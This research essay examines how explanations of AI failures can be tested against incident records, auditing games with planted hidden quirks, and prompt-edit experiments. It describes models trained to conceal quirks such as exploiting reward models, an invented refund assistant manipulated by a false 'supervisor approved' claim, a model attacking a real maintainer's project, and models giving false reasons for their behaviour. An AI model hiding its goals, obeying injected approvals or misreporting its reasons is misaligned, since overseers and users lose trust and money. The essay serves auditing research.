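# Testing explanations of AI failures against independently written incident records

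## What does it mean to check an explanation against an incident record?

An incident record is any document written about a particular failure of an AI system, such as a user's complaint, a bug report or the developer's own account of what went wrong. An explainer is an automated method for stating why a model misbehaved, such as an agent that reads the logs or a tool that reads numbers inside the model. Explainers are hard to grade because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Researchers get round this by planting a fault in a system, or by changing the supposed cause and measuring whether the behaviour changes. Incident records might also serve as ground truth, meaning the answer that a scorer treats as correct, because someone else looked at the same failure for their own reasons and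 wrote down what they thought had happened.

### One failure, four documents

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI assistant to handle refund claims. The assistant is a language model with written instructions and tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. It works well enough for months, but in March it starts approving claims that the marketplace's rules exclude, including one for a lamp the buyer never ordered.

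A seller complains that she has lost £60 on the lamp and wants the money back. She knows about one transaction and nothing about the software behind it.

A support engineer files a bug report that lists six bad refunds and gives the steps to reproduce one of them. He guesses that the order-lookup tool may be broken, because it returned an empty result in four of the six cases.

The marketplace then brings in a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They send 20 false claims twice, once unchanged and once with the sentence "a supervisor has already approved this" added. Their log shows 17 payments for claims with the sentence and one for claims without it.

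Six weeks later the company publishes a postmortem, its own account of the failure and its causes. Its engineers had trained the assistant on old support chats, and a fault in the export had pasted supervisors' internal notes into the customers' messages. In thousands of training examples, a customer's message that mentioned an approval came just before a legitimate refund.

The lamp and the export fault are invented, but records of these kinds exist. *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 study of incidents that users post online, scores each post for credibility and drops those below 5 out of 9. It compares the resulting collection to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report their own reactions to medicines, because both are useful even though no single report is sure to be reliable. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) provides a red-team record. Twenty researchers spent two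 weeks making friendly and hostile requests of six live agents and found ten vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a real postmortem and a useful comparison to the refund case. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward signal in training that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

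### The kinds of explainer

Some explainers read transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model received, wrote and did. Transluce's *Docent Agent* reads a whole collection of them, can compare a failed run with successful runs on the same task, and produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Other systems have a narrower task. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a language model receives a numbered transcript and the actions the agent should have taken, and must identify why the agent failed, the category of failure and the exact step where it happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Those figures are now old, but the handbook's other point still holds, that one transcript can support several causal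 explanations. The refund transcripts would show an empty lookup, a sentence about a supervisor and a payment, and a reader could blame either the lookup or the sentence.

Other tools read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes between input and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which turns those numbers into prose. It uses two further copies of the model. One converts an activation *h* into a text, the other converts the text back into an activation *ĥ*, and training reduces the average squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. This objective favors texts that let the second copy rebuild the original numbers, but it doesn't require those texts to be true.

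The method has still proved useful. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts referred to that language well before the model began writing in it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples. They also found that the texts make false statements about the input at a substantial rate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these errors are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but that errors about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

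Another doubt is whether these texts are explanations at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that some of the evidence for them allows a weaker reading, in which a text identifies content that is present without establishing what that content does. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that when a particular edit to the prompt changed the model's behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, though extended training made the tool worse on some of their tests. For now, a person or an agent usually has to turn the description into a causal claim, and that claim is what a record could confirm or contradict.

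Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples that taught it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a version of the open model OLMo 2 7B that had begun to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers that run on the model's activations, to flag the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour significantly.

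This does not always work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried several attribution methods on habits that OLMo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They retrained the model without the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest, and later without the top 25%. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusals were the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents had the word "valid" near a word like "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. They guess that fine-tuning mostly brings out a character that earlier training had already put there. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, found a different weakness in attribution for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored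 attempts. Ranking training steps only by the size of the update, whatever the behaviour in question, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs.

The easiest way to get an explanation is from the model itself, by asking why it did what it did or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Karvonen and colleagues call this a self-explanation and note that the term does not imply privileged access to the model's own workings. A recent case supports their caution. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project with a real maintainer during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how investigators asked eleven models about the situation, including whether the maintainer was real, and catalogued 15 types of invalid justification in the replies. Mythos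 5 was among the models that most often got the situation wrong.

### Four levels of explanation

The question "Why did the assistant pay for the lamp?" has more than one correct answer. An answer can give the symptom (what went wrong), the trigger (what set it off), the mechanism (what happened inside the system) or the origin (what in training or engineering produced that mechanism). The table sets out the refund case alongside the two real ones.

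| Level | Refund assistant (invented) | Replies in Russian | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Pays claims that the rules exclude | Answers an English prompt in Russian | Uses creature metaphors far too often |
| Trigger | A sentence about a supervisor's approval | Slight, misleading cues about the user's first language | The "Nerdy" instructions, in part |
| Mechanism | The model handles a customer's sentence as a supervisor's note | The model represents the user as a Russian speaker long before it replies | OpenAI gives none |
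| Origin | Internal notes pasted into customers' messages in the training data | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies | A reward that favoured creature words |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a similar split in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They sort causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. One of their examples, close to the refund case, is a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a request limit keeps it from seeing the order history. They also warn that the categories aren't always clearly separate. A reward function is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task.

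No single document in the refund case covers all four levels. The seller's complaint establishes the symptom for one order. The engineer's bug report establishes it for six and includes a wrong guess about the trigger. The red team has good evidence on the trigger but none on where the weakness came from. The postmortem is the only source for the origin. Nobody looked inside the model, so the mechanism is not recorded anywhere. An explainer that reads activations might describe the mechanism perfectly, but its description could not be checked against the record.

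Companies that run such assistants face the same gap. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents already in use, warns that a confirmed failure does not show that the model should change, because the fault may lie in the model, the procedure it was following, the prompt or a tool. Where it can, the system replays the case and varies these one at a time. Where it cannot isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown". Incident records would benefit from the same label at each level. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of recent incidents with AI agents, already does something similar by rating confidence about who acted separately from confidence about why. For one incident at OpenAI, involving a leaked access key and fabricated data, it rates the first high and the second low.

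Comparing explanations at different levels produces false disagreements. Karvonen and colleagues restrict their explanations to claims that can be tested by editing the prompt, which puts them at the level of the trigger. If such a method correctly identified the sentence about the supervisor, a scorer comparing that answer with a postmortem that attributes the failure to the export fault would mark it wrong.

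### When a record is independent

An incident record does little to test an explanation if it only repeats that explanation. The record is independent of the explainer when its author did not see the explainer's output, use the same tool, or rely on the same fallible evidence.

In the simplest case, a record isn't independent because its writers saw the explainer's output. If the marketplace's engineers had the explainer's summary open while they wrote the postmortem, a match between the two would show only that the engineers believed the summary.

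An explainer and an incident record can also share a tool, which is easier to miss, because investigators now use AI themselves. OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, compare training outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs that did not, and the reward signal stood out. That finding may well be right, but an explainer built on Codex that reached the same conclusion would add less support than one built on something else, since it could have the same blind spot as the original investigation.

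The condition on evidence is the hardest to meet. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described a set of incidents with its models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around a model. According to *Deviant Machines*, the company based this partly on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing this. The explanation changed, although it had always been clear who had acted. An explainer that took the same statements at face value in August would have agreed with the July report, but this would have been very little evidence that the report was right, because the report relied partly on those statements too.

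An incident record written by people outside the developer is not necessarily independent of it either. In August 2026, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises investigating a hacking incident. The summary that Pacifici (2026) reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* includes a statement about what OpenAI had redacted.

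An explanation and an incident record can safely rely on the same evidence if that evidence is sound. For example, one bank ledger is enough to establish that £60 left the seller's account. Whether the record is independent also depends on which explainer is being tested. The red team's log came from counting payments, so it is independent of a tool that reads activations, but not of an agent whose only input is the red team's own notes.

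### The proposal

The proposed test starts with a failure that has an independent record. The evaluator gives the explainer whichever it needs of the transcripts, the model and the training data, but keeps the record out of both its input and its own training. The evaluator then notes which of the four levels the record settles, compares the explanation with the record on those levels only, and leaves the others unscored.

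Agreement would count as evidence that the explanation is right, because two separate routes are unlikely to end at the same wrong cause. Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth. Say that the explainer is right with probability *p*, the record with probability *r*, and that each, when wrong, lands at random on one of *k* wrong causes. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

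*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*k*).

An explainer might be right half the time and a record 80% of the time, with nine wrong causes to choose from. If their errors are independent and random, a cause they agree on is about 97% likely to be correct. If they always choose the same wrong cause when both are wrong, that likelihood falls to 80%, which is no better than trusting the record alone.

If the explainer and the record disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With the same numbers, the record is right in 68% of disagreements, the explainer in 17%, and neither in the remaining 15%. A scorer who treats the record as ground truth marks the explainer down every time, including the 17% of cases where the explainer is right. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which checked 253 collected incidents against primary sources, includes an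 example of how this could happen. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. If the headline had been the answer key, an explainer that cleared the agent would have scored zero.

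## How are explanations tested without incident records?

Much of the evidence on how well explainers work comes from planted faults and from experiments that change a supposed cause. In both, researchers check explanations against an answer they produced themselves instead of someone else's account of a failure.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a quirk, a specific unwanted behaviour, into a model. They usually also train the model to deny it. An auditor, who may be a person or an AI agent, then investigates the model and has to work out what the quirk is. To measure what a tool contributes, the researchers run the game with and without it. If auditors find the quirk in 40% of games without the tool and 55% with it, the tool's uplift is 15 percentage points. Engineers test diagnostic software for cloud services in much the same way, by breaking a service on purpose.

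Marks and colleagues proposed these games as a check on audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor who noticed the chocolate still had to find out that the model added it because reward models supposedly score it higher.

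*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. But people can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent won 13% of its games. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%.

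Some of those wins depended on leakage, where the answer reaches the explainer through its own training data. The agents could use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a list of features such as "chocolate in recipes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win when the sparse autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when it had been trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore kept the invented documents out of the training data for their natural-language autoencoder, though they built it from a copy of the quirky model. Agents that used it could find the root cause without searching the model's training data.

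However, it did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse. They trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own quirks, and tried it on a replica of the chocolate-loving model. The replica's answers to 100 questions described 16 of the 52 biases, but none described its goal of pleasing a reward model. A tool's score therefore depends a good deal on whether the game tests for the symptoms or their underlying cause.

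### AuditBench

One model with one hidden quirk is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using 14 different quirks. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers instilled each quirk in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the quirk, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described an AI with the quirk. They then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. With 14 quirks, two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them, this produced 56 models. According to the post that introduced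 *AuditBench*, models that had learned their quirk from documents at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and on about 2% after the stricter training.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model until it has written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), and it may also get an extra tool. It then submits ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the quirk. The researchers ran this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

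With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It generated many different opening passages for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

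One of the tools lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. It shifted the model's activations in a direction that researchers associate with honesty, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. The problem may have been this version of the tool rather than the idea behind it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a different version on the models that had learned from documents, and the agent found 83% to 91% of the quirks, compared with 35% to 39% using the original. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings on this benchmark. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their add-on across all 56 models and 53% for the next-best tool, but the 58.0% in AuditBench's own results would reduce their lead to one point.

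The scoring is also generous, because an agent wins if one of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for the other nine. Someone investigating a real incident would have to decide which of the ten to believe. Few of these games check for false alarms, though *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was a fairly easy test.

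A bigger problem for testing explanations is that the correct answer in AuditBench is the behaviour itself, such as favouring Russia. In the refund case, everyone knew about the behaviour as soon as the first seller complained, and they wanted to know the cause. AuditBench mainly tests whether a tool can find behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. This is useful before a model's release, but it differs from explaining a failure that has already happened.

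### How much the planting matters

Success in these games depends heavily on how the researchers planted the quirk. AuditBench planted the same 14 quirks in different ways. Averaged over all the tools, its agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their quirks from documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned them from conversations and had the stricter training.

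Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason why some planted quirks are easy to spot. They took models from before and after training on a narrow topic, fed both versions 10,000 samples of unrelated text, and compared their activations on the first five tokens. For the token at position *j*, the difference is

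*δ*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ(after) − *h*ⱼ(before),

averaged over all the samples. Since the text has nothing to do with the topic, one might expect this average to contain little information about it. In fact it contained a great deal. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced baking instructions. An agent with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat.

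A tool could therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting traces of the fault having been deliberately planted, which an accidental fault might not leave. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces, but they could not rule out other problems.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, more directly tested the effect of planting. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks into small models. The quirks were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military discussion. A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so they tuned the training until the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language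 models that answer questions about another model's activations.

On average, the oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate was only 10.8% for the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's normal training. It was 16.3% for models that learned a quirk only by imitating another quirky model's answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are probably not noise.

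The remedy that Minder and colleagues suggested, mixing in unrelated data, did not work reliably here. It made the quirk substantially harder for the oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger systems. Still, the most realistic ways of planting quirks tended to produce the ones that were hardest to identify, which suggests that auditing games overstate how well the tools work.

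### Editing the prompt

A counterfactual test can start from a failure that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues automated such tests in CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Most of its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The system has the target model answer each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

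In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", 1 of 30 answers contained it. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

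The agent also tested other explanations. To check whether the rest of the script had confused Gemma, it gave Gemma the function on its own, and the error rate was 93%. Adding a comment that explained what each number does only lowered the error rate to 73%.

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a given edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. The gap guards against chance. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference is at most

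√(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. A change of 15 points could easily be luck, while one of 50 points almost certainly isn't. Renaming the parameters produced a change of 83 points. The false claims are not silly ones, because each was an idea that the agent had thought worth testing.

Such experiments can also show that a model gave the wrong reason for its own behaviour. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model always included it, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

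### Why the written explanations don't count

Each investigation also produces a written explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. They find the explanations often compelling, though they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

The randomNum case shows why this is sensible. One theory was that Gemma had noticed the problem but kept quiet to be helpful. When the agent explicitly asked Gemma to look for bugs, the error rate fell from 87% to 43%. The agent's report lists the theory as refuted because the mistake persisted. But a 44-point drop is large, and under the researchers' thresholds it would count neither for nor against a claim, so a reader who saw only the word "refuted" would be too confident that the theory was wrong.

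This raises a problem for using incident records as an answer key. A postmortem is also a written explanation, and the people who wrote it may have run fewer experiments than CHIVE's agent, or none. If a dozen controlled experiments don't make an explanation good enough to be an answer key, there must be some other reason to use a postmortem as one. There may be such a reason, since a company's engineers can inspect the training data and the code, while CHIVE works only with prompts and answers.

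### Three tools without uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. An agent read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of the tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment itself.

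The table gives the results for Gemma-3-27B with three models as the agent. Each score is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Available to the agent | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
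| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result held for a second target model and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for the tools.

The tools' output did affect the agent's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 was more likely to judge that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

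In one failure, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The agent concluded that Gemma had come up with a famous streamer's name itself and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned slightly towards the right answer, because it noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

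Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something the prompt doesn't explain, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, so the auditor only has to notice what doesn't belong. In ordinary use, the cause is usually part of the prompt, and a tool that lists it along with everything else in the prompt doesn't identify it as the cause.

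The null result covers a limited range of questions, though. Prompt edits test only what triggers a behaviour, so a tool that traced a failure to a corrupted training file would get no credit. Karvonen and colleagues also leave out any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, which would exclude an assistant that deletes a customer's files once in ten thousand sessions.

### If an experiment is possible, why use a record?

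Neither kind of test shows that a tool would have explained a failure that happened in use. The closest example is the model that answered English prompts in Russian. Nobody planted that fault, and researchers used the natural-language autoencoder to find the mismatched training examples that caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, which had finished training before the finding was published, and asked for the five most likely causes. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six out of ten. They expect that a leading model could guess roughly the right cause of almost any odd behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. If so, choosing between possible causes is harder than coming up with them.

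An experiment is usually a better way to choose between explanations than a document, which is a serious objection to using incident records. In the refund case, the red team had already identified the trigger by sending the same claims with and without the supervisor sentence. A postmortem that named the same trigger would add very little, and if it named a different one, most people would rightly believe the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues accept a similar point about their own benchmark, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see the result. They defend the benchmark as a stand-in, because a tool that does well where its answers can be checked gives more reason to trust it where they can't.

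The objection is weaker for causes in training or engineering. To prove by experiment that the export fault led to the bad refunds, someone would have to correct the old support chats, retrain the assistant and try the false claims again. An outsider doesn't have the chats, and the company may see no point in paying for the experiment once it has fixed the fault. Investigators of real incidents sometimes try to rerun the original conversation, but they can't if the company has withdrawn the model or the websites it was using have changed. An engineer who opened the export file and saw supervisors' notes among the customers' messages has evidence that editing a prompt couldn't provide.

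Records are less promising for questions about what happened inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues mention a model that may have behaved differently because it suspected a test but never wrote this down. There is no clean experiment to test for this suspicion, and the engineers who write the postmortem can't observe it either. They may well use the same activation-reading tools that the record was supposed to check.

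## Which failures get a record, and what do complaints, bug reports and red-team logs leave out?

The refund assistant paid some people who were owed nothing, and they had no reason to complain. The seller complained because she had lost £60. A failure leaves an incident record only if someone notices it, recognises it as a fault and reports it. Someone else then has to take the report seriously, and the report has to still exist when an investigator looks for it. Some failures are lost at each step, and subtle ones are lost more often than conspicuous ones.

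An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort a collection of records. Suppose an assistant puts Thai characters into English answers as often as it writes code that works but runs slowly. Users notice 90% of the stray characters and 30% of the slow code. Of the users who notice, 90% see the characters as a fault, but only 30% see the slow code as one, since it might already be as fast as possible. If one in ten of the users who see a fault reports it, the collection will include 8.1% of the character mistakes and 0.9% of the slow code. With nine reports of stray characters for every report of slow code, an explainer's average score would depend almost entirely on how well it explains stray characters.

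### Claude in August and September 2025

In two episodes at Anthropic, users complained before the company's own tests had found anything, and several overlapping faults looked like one general decline.

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of poor work by Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Many complained about broken code or contradictory answers. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly changed it.

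*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, September 17, 2025) attributes bad answers from Claude to three separate faults in the systems that run it. The oldest, a routing fault, began on August 5 and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer input limit. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault far more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user could get a series of bad answers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

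On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt Claude's output. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2.

A compiler fault appeared at almost the same time. When Claude picks its next token, the servers first search for the most probable candidates, using a fast, approximate method. New code exposed an old compiler bug that sometimes made this search drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault was hard to study because it came and went with unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running, and the same prompt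 could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5, and thought it had probably affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests too.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's performance, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The complaints were of limited help because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic called the result "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with a server change it had made that day.

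The company's account also changed as it learned more. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had found and resolved two issues. Their dates and models match the routing fault and the compiler fault. The log did not mention the corrupted output, although Anthropic had reversed the change that caused it a week earlier, and it listed complaints about Opus 4.1 as still under investigation. On September 17, the postmortem included Opus 4.1 among the models with corrupted output. Until then, an explainer that named this fault would have looked wrong when checked against the log.

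### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic described a similar episode on April 23, 2026, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time all three causes were in the software around the model, and the model itself had not changed.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium. On April 7, the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off.

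A bug in the handling of Claude's reasoning followed on March 26. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session quicker and cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it was doing what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

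On April 16, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect with a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They withdrew the word limits on April 20.

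Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

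After identifying the bug, Anthropic ran its automated code-review tool on the changes that had introduced it. The tool found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when running on Opus 4.6. This is a small example of using a real failure to test an explainer, though one bug is very little evidence of how reliable either model is.

The table puts the six faults side by side, with the dates from the two postmortems.

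| Fault | Dates | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, mostly from August 29 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | August 25 to September 12, 2025 | Worse answers that came and went |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
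| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits running out early |
| Word limits | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Worse code |

The date of a complaint can help narrow down the cause even when the user knows nothing about it. Of the three faults in 2026, only the lower effort setting could explain a complaint about a session on March 15. A complaint about April 2 could be due to either that setting or the deleted reasoning, and one about April 18 only to the word limits. A complaint about a session on April 12, from someone using the latest version, fits none of the three. Either that session went badly by chance or Anthropic's list of faults is incomplete.

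However, complaints are a poor guide to when a fault began. The routing fault started on August 5, 2025, but it was rare, and complaints became widespread only in late August. By then Anthropic had introduced two more faults.

### When users are not believed

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) reports that some users in the 2026 episode felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong. Measurements can help users be taken more seriously. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning depth had measurably declined.

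InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified, though the postmortem does not confirm all of her claims. Her analysis is much stronger evidence of a decline than a remark that Claude feels less intelligent. It would still be hard to tell from the sessions alone how much of the decline came from the lower effort setting and how much from the deleted reasoning, since both faults were active for almost two weeks and either might make Claude act before it had thought enough.

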